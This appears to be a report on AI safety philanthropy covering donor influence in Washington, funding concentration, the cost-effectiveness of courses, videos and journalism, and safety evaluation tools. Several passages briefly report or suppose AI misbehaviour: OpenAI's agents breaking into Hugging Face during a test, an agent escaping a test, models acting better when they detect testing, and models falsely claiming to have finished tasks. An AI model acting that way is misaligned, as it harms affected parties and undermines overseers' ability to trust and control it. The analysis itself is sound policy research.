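The most convincing case for donors is that people paid by companies or governments may be less free to criticise AI companies. Kahn reported that former OpenAI employees had signed agreements that could cost them their shares if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing its paperwork, but some of Kahn's sources still feared losing their shares. A safety researcher on a company's payroll also has obvious reasons not to argue that the company should stop. A government may be freer to criticise, but it may also want AI investment, and its testers need companies to give them early access to models.

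Companies can give money without influencing some of these decisions. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects the Alignment Project chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That commitment protects the choice of research projects, but it doesn't fund investigative reporting or campaigns for stricter laws. Donors can fund both, as Tallinn does with the Tarbell Center. This work costs little compared with training models, so donors would still have reason to fund it even if companies paid for all the technical research.

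### What mandatory disclosure would settle

Anthropic has proposed that AI developers tell the public how they allocate their computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Disclosure is voluntary, and a company could withhold figures that looked bad. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside auditors, but Gan points out that it does not require any computing power for safety research.

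A useful law would require every large developer to report a full year's spending on research computing, salaries and outside grants, using the same definitions. Work that serves both safety and capability should have its own category, so that readers can calculate low and high estimates of safety spending. Companies should also report how much computing power their safety teams requested and how much they received. OpenAI's accounts would then have shown that it refused such requests, which the public instead learned from anonymous staff after the team had gone.

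Such reports would show whether 6% is normal, how far each company is from one-third, and whether safety's share falls when competition gets harder. They would also help donors avoid paying for research that companies already fund. They couldn't show whether the research had made anyone safer, and a company could meet a target with expensive experiments that taught it little. Independent researchers would still need access to the results and the models to judge whether the research had improved safety.

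## The view that donors backed the wrong risks and gained too much influence

Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and that too little money goes into making it safe, and still think donors chose the wrong things to fund. Researchers who study the harms AI already causes say donors funded work on speculative catastrophes and gave very little to work on bias, surveillance, jobs and children's safety. Some journalists, officials and people in the technology industry complain that a few donors built a network that made extreme risk look like settled opinion, then used that network to steer policy. These critics disagree about the remedy, since the researchers generally want binding rules on AI companies now and the Trump administration's officials want very few rules.

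Both complaints centre on effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum. Its three big causes are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, which include AI, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Moskovitz and Tuna took up EA's ideas early, though Tuna prefers to talk about the ideas rather than the label.

### Money and attention for present harms

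In Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and what the predictions were based on. He also doubted that Congress would return to the subject once it had acted.

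Their criticism is partly about money and partly about attention. Nobody can say how large the funding gap was, because there is no yearly total for philanthropy on present harms. But catastrophic risk was also poorly funded in 2023, when McAleese found only about $80 million from the main funders. Some donors were already funding work on jobs, too. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes a $60 million study, partly funded by Sam Altman, of how 3,000 people on low incomes used monthly cash payments.

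It is also doubtful that the money spent on catastrophic AI risks would otherwise have gone to present harms such as biased algorithms. Moskovitz and Tuna would more likely have spent it on fighting malaria, because they choose causes by how much good they expect a dollar to do. The largest share of their giving has gone to global health, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium, as Forbes India reported.

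Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health has for many years received "much more money than AI" (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). That was true in the past. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, cites more than $2.6 billion in donations to the charities GiveWell recommends (*La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*). Global health's lead may not last, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend about as much on AI in 2026 as it gave to all causes in 2025.

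Attention is harder to measure. Raji thought that the groups working on present harms were less organised than the EA network and had less money. In September 2023 several of them, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, held their own briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not extinction. If he is right, years of spending on catastrophic risk did not stop the public from worrying about these problems. The spending could still have drawn attention away from them in Congress, where a few staff members decide what a senator reads.

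### Humanity AI

The main alternative source of money is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that in October 2025 announced $500 million over five years. *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* (Almeida, 2026) lists its members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. In its launch announcement, the MacArthur Foundation described them as supporters of the arts, labour, democracy, education and security.

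Humanity AI is mainly a response to AI companies, not to effective altruism. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025).

The first grants from its shared fund came in May 2026. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* says the announcement totalled more than $18 million: $8 million for twelve organisations at $500,000 each, $3 million for a project on AI and civic life led by the research institute Data & Society, and $10 million for a later open call. Twelve grants of $500,000 make $6 million, not $8 million. Depending on which figure is right, the fund had awarded only about $9 million to $11 million before the open call, or roughly 2% of the $500 million.

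In the open call that followed on 10 September, Humanity AI (2026) invited American non-profits to propose projects led by the people AI affects, such as workers, students and artists. The call covers education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. It does not list bias or surveillance as separate subjects, although a project on software that monitors workers could fit under labour.

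The coalition is probably spending more than its shared fund, since members also make their own grants. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, announced $10 million for work that matches Humanity AI's aims. If members spend the full sum evenly, they will give $100 million a year. That is more than the main AI safety funders awarded in 2023, but less than a fifth of what they awarded in 2025 and about a sixteenth of what they expect to award in 2026. So the complaint that present harms get less money has become stronger since Raji made it, even with a new coalition on her side.

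Other large foundations are spending on AI but putting little of that money into either kind of safety. The Gates Foundation committed $1 billion in September 2026 to using AI in health, education and farming, according to Boston 25 News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. The OpenAI Foundation is a partial exception. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the money will support health research and address AI's effects on jobs and on children's mental health. If a tenth of that went to jobs and children, it would equal a year of Humanity AI's spending. But the OpenAI Foundation controls an AI company, so its grants may not reassure people who want independent critics.

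### Fellows in Congress

The charge of political influence became widely known in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government offices. The three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

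Politico also listed large grants to policy and research organisations. The best-funded was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's grant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, to launch | $55 million | before its 2019 launch |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Horizon's first fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
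| RAND, on AI risks | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. He saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not select fellows for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct them to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", and also said that it valued ideological diversity. This did not require applicants to believe in long-term AI risk, but it probably influenced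 who applied.

Fortune (2023) summarised Politico's report as showing "covert" influence. That word is too strong for the fellowship, because Horizon published its fellows' biographies on its website. It better fits one other episode, in April 2023, when Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a plan under which companies would need a licence to build advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the plan was not final, and that its funders could not influence its conclusions.

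Every Horizon fellow who has finished the fellowship has stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, counts this as a success, but a critic could cite it as evidence that the fellowship's influence continues after the salaries end. Both sides told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had too few staff who understood technology, so a government that hired its own experts would have less need of Horizon.

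### The charge in 2025 and 2026

Researchers and ethics experts made the charge first, and the White House later took it up. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would suit it and burden its rivals (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The next month he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups and found that much of their money came from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

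In September 2026, after leading AI executives called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In a memo that then circulated in the White House, an outside Trump adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). The last complaint is about global health and animal welfare, not AI funding.

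News outlets and activists make more specific claims. Fox News's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) ties Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion AI plan to a push for regulation. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extends the charge to fellowships for journalists. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* claims that the network is copying a California AI law in Utah, Nebraska, Florida and Georgia.

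Weiss-Blatt's estimate of $1 billion is plausible as a total up to late 2025, but about half of it could be Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, much of which is still in an endowment. Most of the rest paid for research and training, not publicity. Sacks also pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China, but 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison provides almost no evidence about donors.

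Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out, so he has an interest in light regulation. He may still be right, and he shares one concern with Raji, who warned in 2023 that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could meet the conditions. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. That holds only if the rules exempt smaller models, and a start-up that wanted to build an advanced model would still face the same costs with far less money.

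### How concentrated the money is

The grant data support the claim that a few people control most of the funding. Open Philanthropy made about 57% of the awards McAleese counted for 2023. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, made about 73% of the main funders' awards in 2025 and expects to make about 64% in 2026. The three largest funders account for roughly nine-tenths of the total in each of those two years. Each grant is counted under the funder that chose it, even if someone else supplied the money.

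Some grantees depend almost completely on Coefficient Giving, which provided nearly all of CSET's funding in 2023. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. People who depend on one funder may keep quiet even if the funder never interferes. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Washington researcher complained that policymakers had skipped the question "Is there risk?" but would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing funding.

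The share that goes to policy is much less certain, because the main funders don't publish it. RAND's AI grant alone was about 12% of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety in 2023. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's two funds awarded about $400 million, and it put its grants for technical safety, security and building up the field at $351 million. If the whole difference went to policy, the share would again be about 12%. But the true share could be well above that, because some policy fellowships may count as building up the field and some policy grants may be unpublished.

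Donors can gain a lot of influence by spending a small share of their money on policy, so a low percentage doesn't refute the claim that they have too much. Horizon's first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving awarded for AI in 2025, but it put people who understood AI into offices that had almost none.

It is harder to show that the money created the agreement about extreme risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped start the online "rationalist" movement, had been warning about superintelligent AI since the 2000s, well before large donors arrived. Money did help make the agreement visible. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", had received its $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier. But some signatories held senior jobs at AI companies and didn't need a grant.

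Concentrated funding also makes shared funders weak evidence of coordination. When one organisation makes most of the awards, almost any two groups in the field will have a funder in common, whether or not they planned anything together. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, relies heavily on shared funders, past jobs and political donations to claim that the campaign for slower AI development in 2026 was planned in advance. It also says that Tallinn currently leads the Future of Life Institute, although the institute's president is Max Tegmark. A better test of donor influence would be to compare what think tanks recommended before and after they received grants, or to see whether they ever publish findings that their main funder dislikes.

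The network has had mixed results in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that it gained access to senators' offices in 2023, but that by September 2026 the administration was trying to prevent AI regulation. Forlini also cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Donors may have contributed to that figure, but so may the Hugging Face break-in and AI executives' warnings.

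### Disclosure, lobbying and shared work

Donors' defenders are partly right that the network is hardly secret, since funders publish many of their grants. But Levine would not tell Politico how much more Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows after the first grant, and Coefficient Giving still keeps some grants private. Groups that run campaigns can disclose even less. Irreplaceable, which pays organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts against AI, names no donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. One of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Publishing donors' names would do such groups little harm and would remove much of the suspicion.

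They also reply that the industry spends more on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of that money, though, came from Anthropic, which favours regulation. The comparison is a good argument against singling out the donors, but it doesn't excuse undisclosed influence on either side.

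The most relevant reply to Raji's concerns is that some work reduces both present and future harms. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious failures could cover both a chatbot that harmed a child and an agent that escaped from a test. Groups have also begun to work together. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose founders include people from the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty, has more than 50 member organisations and aims to make AI "safe, democratized, and fair". But a shared law helps with both problems only if someone pays to enforce both parts, and research on biased algorithms does not help stop an AI system from resisting human control.

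### Too little in total, too much in one part

Critics can think that donors backed the wrong risks and also that they gave too little. Suppose a critic thinks AI safety, broadly defined, should get $1 billion a year, with $300 million for catastrophic risks and $700 million for present harms. In 2025 the main funders awarded $548 million, nearly all for catastrophic risks, and Humanity AI plans to add about $100 million a year for present harms. Leaving out smaller sums, the total is about $650 million. This critic would consider that about $350 million too little overall, but about $250 million too much for catastrophic risks.

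Someone worried about donors' influence might want more money for technical research but less for policy work that depends on one donor. Comparing total giving with what companies spend would not settle how to divide the money, because the ratio would be the same however donors divided it.

The $700 million target is invented, but the example also shows why cutting spending on catastrophic risk would not satisfy Raji. Moskovitz and Tuna might well move the money to malaria, and work on AI's present harms would still be $600 million short.

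## What money for public education on AI risk has bought

People who want to move money between catastrophic risks and present harms assume that the money has an effect. Public education is a good place to check because anyone can look at the courses and videos it produces, many of which cost little to make. If these teach people something true that they go on to use, donors missed a large opportunity by funding so few. The small budgets did little harm if viewers forget the material within a week, or if the only people who watch already worry about AI. The evidence so far gives a rough cost per minute of viewers' attention, but very little information about whether it changes what they know or do.

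### Courses

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Over 10,000 people have taken them, according to its *About us* page. The organisation has raised $71 million, some of it from Coefficient Giving, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants, mostly to people who want to change careers or start projects. Most of the income is recent. BlueDot raised only $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. The total raised is equivalent to $7,100 per participant, but a course place costs less because some of the money went on grants and some is probably still unspent.

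BlueDot Impact wants its students to work in AI safety. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates of that year's course, or 37% of the cohort, were later working more or less full-time in the field, up from 18 when the course began. BlueDot credits the course with only about 20 of the 105 newcomers and says it helped the other 85 find good openings. It estimated the 20 by comparing participants' answers to a 2024 survey with the career plans they described in 2022.

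Those 20 people are about 6% of the cohort. If the same share held for everyone BlueDot has trained, its courses would have brought 600 extra people into the field. Even counting all the money BlueDot raised, apart from the grants, as course spending, each of the 600 would have cost about $97,000. That would be a bargain, at roughly half a year's pay at the 2023 median for Google DeepMind. But the 6% may not hold for later courses, which were much larger and included some people studying biosecurity. If the share were 1%, each person would have cost nearly $600,000.

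BlueDot's more recent claims are less useful than its 2022 figures. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 programmes and found that only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their results. It also points out that BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role, explain its method or give the number of graduates behind the percentage. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* calls direct measurement of its impact very difficult, which is fair, but BlueDot could easily publish the number of graduates behind its 25% figure.

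### Video

Videos reach far more people than courses do, but advertising brings in little, and most of the channels depend on donations. One creator of AI safety videos earned about $4 per 1,000 views on a ten-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on a single video for the channel AI in Context. At those rates, the video would need 18 million to 32 million views to recover its cost.

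In 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out what donors get for this money. Austin Chen founded Manifund and Marcus Abramovitch chooses grants there, so they were partly assessing the kind of work they support. They gathered these costs, among others:

| Channel | Cost | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4,395,132 | Total confirmed by the channel |
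| Robert Miles | about $1 million | Ten years at $100,000, the average of three years' grants |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 of income | Two years, half of it or more for the host's time |
| AI Species | $200,000 | Half of it for the creator's time |
| AI in Context, one video | $126,000 | $50,750 of direct costs, the rest staff time |

They counted unpaid work at its market rate, because otherwise a creator who took no salary could look cheap. They also subtracted income from sponsors and advertisements. Their first estimate for Rational Animations, based on public grants, was about $3.5 million, which was a fifth too low. Estimates for channels that never replied may have similar errors.

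The study measures results in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Where a creator supplied no better data, Chen and Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watches 33% of a video. Qa is the value of the audience. It is set at 1 for a random member of the human population and is usually between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the American president might get a billion. Qf measures how well the video conveys its message and how much that message matters, compared with the average Robert Miles video. If two minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.5. Qm rates the message by the evaluator's own values, from −1 to 1. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause and −1 to one with the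 opposite of the preferred message.

Good channels got 150 to 300 adjusted minutes (2.5 to 5 hours) per dollar. The best results came from channels that earn some of their own income and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse.

Miles has explained AI risk on YouTube for about ten years, partly with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The estimate for his channel depends heavily on the weights. Viewers have watched about 31.6 million minutes of his videos, and dividing by $1 million gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. His Qf is 1 by definition, and Chen and Abramovitch set his audience weight, Qa, at 12. If Qm is also 1, the result is about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. With the Qa of 4 that they gave Rational Animations, the same viewing time would give about 126.

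The weight of 12 came from an informal survey. Abramovitch told critics that he had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and that everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch thinks the weight may be too low. But people in the field are the viewers the videos influenced most, so their answers are weak evidence about the rest of the audience. If Miles had recruited only those three, each would have cost about $330,000, but a sample of 50 probably missed most of the people he influenced.

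The unadjusted minutes are more reliable, and they compare well with what advertising buys. The table adds a 27-minute short film that won a $20,000 grand prize from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It had 507,000 views, and the calculation assumes the average viewer watched a third of it.

| Way of spending the money | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, 2025 | about 7.5 |
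| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | about 8 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Robert Miles's channel | 32 |
| FLI's prize-winning film | about 230 |

Before any weighting, a dollar spent on Miles's channel buys about four times as many viewer minutes as a dollar spent on a Super Bowl slot. Chen and Abramovitch give the Super Bowl audience a weight of 3, and with both sets of weights his advantage rises to about sixteen times, so three-quarters of it comes from the weighting. The film's figure makes the donor's money look more effective than it was, because a prize may not cover the winner's costs and pays the losers nothing for their work.

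Creators disputed the data as well as the weights. One, who posts short clips on TikTok, had received a score of 18 but calculated 389 after correcting his viewing figures and costs. He counted $8,000 for the four weeks of his grant, while Abramovitch insisted on counting $26,000 for 13 weeks, including the unpaid ones. With the creator's viewing figures and Abramovitch's costs, the score would be about 120. The creator also said that viewers watched only 12% of the length of his most popular podcasts, so the 33% assumption would nearly triple the true figure for a podcast like his. He found that the 17 million views the study credited to FLI's podcast were for FLI's whole channel, and put the podcast's own total at about 1 million.

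These figures are averages, so they don't show what another dollar would achieve. According to Abramovitch, Rational Animations has spent more than all the other channels combined and has the most views, but it ranked eighth per dollar. Returns may fall as a channel grows, or animation may simply be expensive. A donor considering another grant to the channel would need to know the cost and audience of its next video. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote three months of full-time training for twenty new creators, who may get far smaller audiences than the established channels.

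The more serious objection is that the study doesn't measure learning. Percy, a commenter, wrote that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs or behaviour, and that a more accurate title would ask about the cost per view. Lucia, another commenter, wanted the calculation to link spending to views, and views to some change in the world. 80,000 Hours had the same problem with its own videos. It thought an hour of watching could be worth anything from a three-hundredth to a third of an hour spent reading its website, a hundredfold range, but considered the videos good value even at the low end.

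### Books and campaigns

A book reaches fewer people than a popular video but holds their attention for hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book directly persuaded Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but at a meeting planned with one representative in autumn 2026, at least six came in with questions.

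One persuaded legislator may be worth more than a million viewers, and Chen and Abramovitch's audience weight allows for that. But a single case doesn't give a success rate, which would also have to count the members of Congress who ignored the argument or rejected it as extreme. The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of education from that of events. Soares's crowded meeting came after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning about human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the book prepared Casar and others to react to such events. That's plausible, and it would mean that education can take effect months after someone pays for it.

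FLI and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also want laws and commitments from politicians. They can easily count views and signatures, but a campaign can collect plenty of both without changing a vote. It can also succeed through a few well-chosen meetings, which viewing figures don't measure.

### Journalism

Manifund's grant database lists about $26.0 million in awards to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn (Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). The center places reporters in newsrooms and pays for individual projects. A 2026 round offered freelancers and staff reporters $1,000 to $20,000 each (Otoibhi, 2026, *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*). BlueDot now also funds journalists, writers and video creators, with grants of $20,000 to $200,000.

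In October 2026 Tarbell began offering larger sums, pledging $10 million by the end of 2027 to news organisations and other ambitious AI reporting projects (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Semafor). Its first two grants were $480,000 for the video show "Machine Gods" and $250,000 for the Power and Influence team at the American public broadcaster NPR, together 7% of the pledge. Applications for this round close on 11 December (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

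"Machine Gods" is free and comes out twice a week. If its grant covers one year, Tarbell is paying about $4,600 an episode. At YouTube's promotion price, that would buy about 37,000 viewer-minutes. An episode would match that if fewer than 2,000 people each watched for 20 minutes. The hosts, Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, should manage that easily because they already had a following from their podcast "Hard Fork". But with that following and NPR as a partner, they might have made the show without Tarbell. In that case, the grant bought few extra viewers, even if many people watch.

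The evidence on quality comes mostly from people who gave Tarbell money. Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended a $10,000 donation, wrote that Tarbell's journalists had read his papers, asked critical questions, and written articles with far fewer factual errors than usual. Abramovitch also donated, but worried that Tarbell wanted to grow very quickly and had not been especially cost-effective. Mowshowitz doubted that people who wanted to do this work needed fellowships, since there was already much more technology reporting than before. Manifund publishes all three reviews.

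Kai Williams wrote for the newsletter Understanding AI with Tarbell's support until the newsletter put him on its own payroll. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* told subscribers that their money now made his work possible. If readers regularly take over the cost, a short grant can lead to years of reporting. Tarbell could strengthen its case considerably by publishing what share of its former fellows still cover AI two years later and who pays them.

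Tarbell leaves editorial decisions to the newsrooms, which partly answers the charge that donors manufacture concern. But it chooses which subjects to fund, including AI companies' conduct, lobbying, labour markets and China, as well as AI's "transformative potential". A newspaper with a team funded to cover AI companies will run more stories about them, even if nobody at Tarbell reads a draft.

### Can the programmes take credit for public opinion?

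According to figures from the pollster David Shor, which Mowshowitz reproduces, 64% of American voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. People who think the danger remote may still agree, because the wording is only that AI "could" be a threat. More voters, 80%, expect widespread job losses within five to ten years, a fear that the programmes described here have done less to promote. Voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime.

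The timing counts against giving education programmes most of the credit. Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had increased as much in the week after Coxon's resignation as in the whole previous year. That year included a bestselling argument for extinction risk, millions of minutes of video and dozens of funded reporters, along with everything else that happened in AI.

But this doesn't prove that the programmes achieved nothing. They may have trained the journalists who explained the news or convinced the legislators who responded to it, and people who had already seen a good explanation of AI risk may have taken the news more seriously. National polls can't separate these effects from those of the news itself, because almost everyone heard the same news at the same time and the polls don't record what each respondent had watched or read.

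### What the industry spends on persuasion

Donors are much closer to the AI industry in spending on public persuasion than in total spending. BlueDot, Tarbell, Rational Animations and Miles have received about $102 million to date, including roughly $1 million for Miles. The industry's political donations before the 2026 midterm elections total more than $180 million, which is less than twice as much. By comparison, the industry's capital expenditure in 2025 was 750 times total AI safety giving.

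The comparison overstates the donors' spending relative to the industry's. BlueDot trains a workforce more than it persuades the public, and without it the donors' total falls to about $31 million. The industry's $180 million is nearly six times that, though it covers only one election season and leaves out lobbyists' pay and product advertising, which also shape what people think of AI. One 30-second Super Bowl slot costs $8 million, more than Rational Animations and Miles have cost to date. The donors' total, however, leaves out campaign groups such as ControlAI.

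The industry also funds both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, which opposes Leading the Future and backs stronger safeguards. That gift counts as industry spending when money is sorted by donor, though its aim is closer to the philanthropists'.

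At YouTube's promotion price, $180 million would buy about 1.4 billion viewer-minutes. If Mox's average of 120 minutes per dollar held at that scale, a donor could get as many for $12 million. But people choose to watch a video about AI risk, so its viewers are probably more likely to be interested already. A political advertisement also reaches people who would never look for one, and its sponsor can aim it at a close race. Each minute of the industry's advertising may therefore do more to change an election, but a willing viewer probably learns more about how an AI system can go wrong from 20 minutes of video than from forty advertisements.

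### What a controlled trial would measure

A video funder could settle much of this cheaply. It could recruit several thousand people, show a random half of them a video about AI risk and the other half an equally long video about something else, then question both groups straight away and again three months later. The questions should cover four things:

- what people understood, including facts that make AI look less dangerous, so that a video can't score well just by frightening them
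- how likely they think a catastrophe is
- how much AI matters to them compared with other issues
- whether they did anything, such as starting a course or writing to a representative

A standard rule of thumb gives the size of each group as 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the share of people who already hold a belief and d is the smallest change the trial should be able to detect. If 64% already think AI could threaten humanity, detecting a rise of three percentage points takes about 4,100 people in each group. Assuming each person is surveyed twice at $5 per survey, the trial would cost about $82,000, or 2% of what Rational Animations has spent. The funder should keep in touch with both groups so that, after the next serious AI incident, it can check whether those who had seen the video reacted differently. This would test Mowshowitz's idea that education prepares people for the news.

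Ordinary viewers stop watching early, unlike people in a paid study, who watch to the end. In a second trial, researchers could send a link to a random half of the participants and compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they clicked. The measured effect would be smaller but closer to what a donor's money achieves.

Courses need a longer trial that tracks participants' careers. If 37% of participants end up in AI safety and 31% would have done so anyway, as BlueDot's estimate for 2022 implies, the trial would need about 1,000 people in each group by the same rule. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024, enough for a trial of that size. It could use a lottery to decide which applicants near its cut-off to admit. Without a lottery, it could compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed, since it already assesses applicants automatically against set criteria. Some rejected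 applicants would study elsewhere, which would make the course look less effective than it is.

Campaigns deal with too few legislators for a trial that large, but they could still learn more than they do now. A group such as ControlAI could list 200 legislators, brief a random half in the spring and the rest in the autumn, and count the bills and public statements each half supports before the autumn briefings begin. The group would lose little, since its staff could hardly meet all 200 at once anyway.

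## What money for safety tools has bought

Safety tools are easier to judge than videos about AI risk, because people can point to the faults a tool has found, while it takes a controlled trial to find out whether a video has changed anyone's mind. Donors have paid for some of the best-known test suites and for the two non-profits that OpenAI let into its offices in 2026 after its agents attacked another company. Those non-profits found a good deal on budgets that were tiny by the industry's standards. More money would have let them hire more people and run more tests, but it wouldn't have given them more time inside OpenAI.

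### What the tools do

A company deciding whether to release an AI model might start with a test suite, which is a set of scored tasks that show whether the model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers. Cybench, created by Percy Liang's group at Stanford University, tests for cybersecurity risks, and LAB-Bench tests for biological ones. A high score doesn't show whether the model would ever use the ability.

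An auditing tool searches for bad behaviour by putting a model into many invented situations, such as an office job in which it could hide a mistake, and picking out suspicious responses for a person to read. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

An interpretability tool records the numbers that pass through an AI model's network while it works. Researchers try to link patterns in those numbers to ideas or aims. If a pattern linked to deception appears while the model is claiming to have finished a task, they know to check that claim, though they may have misread the pattern.

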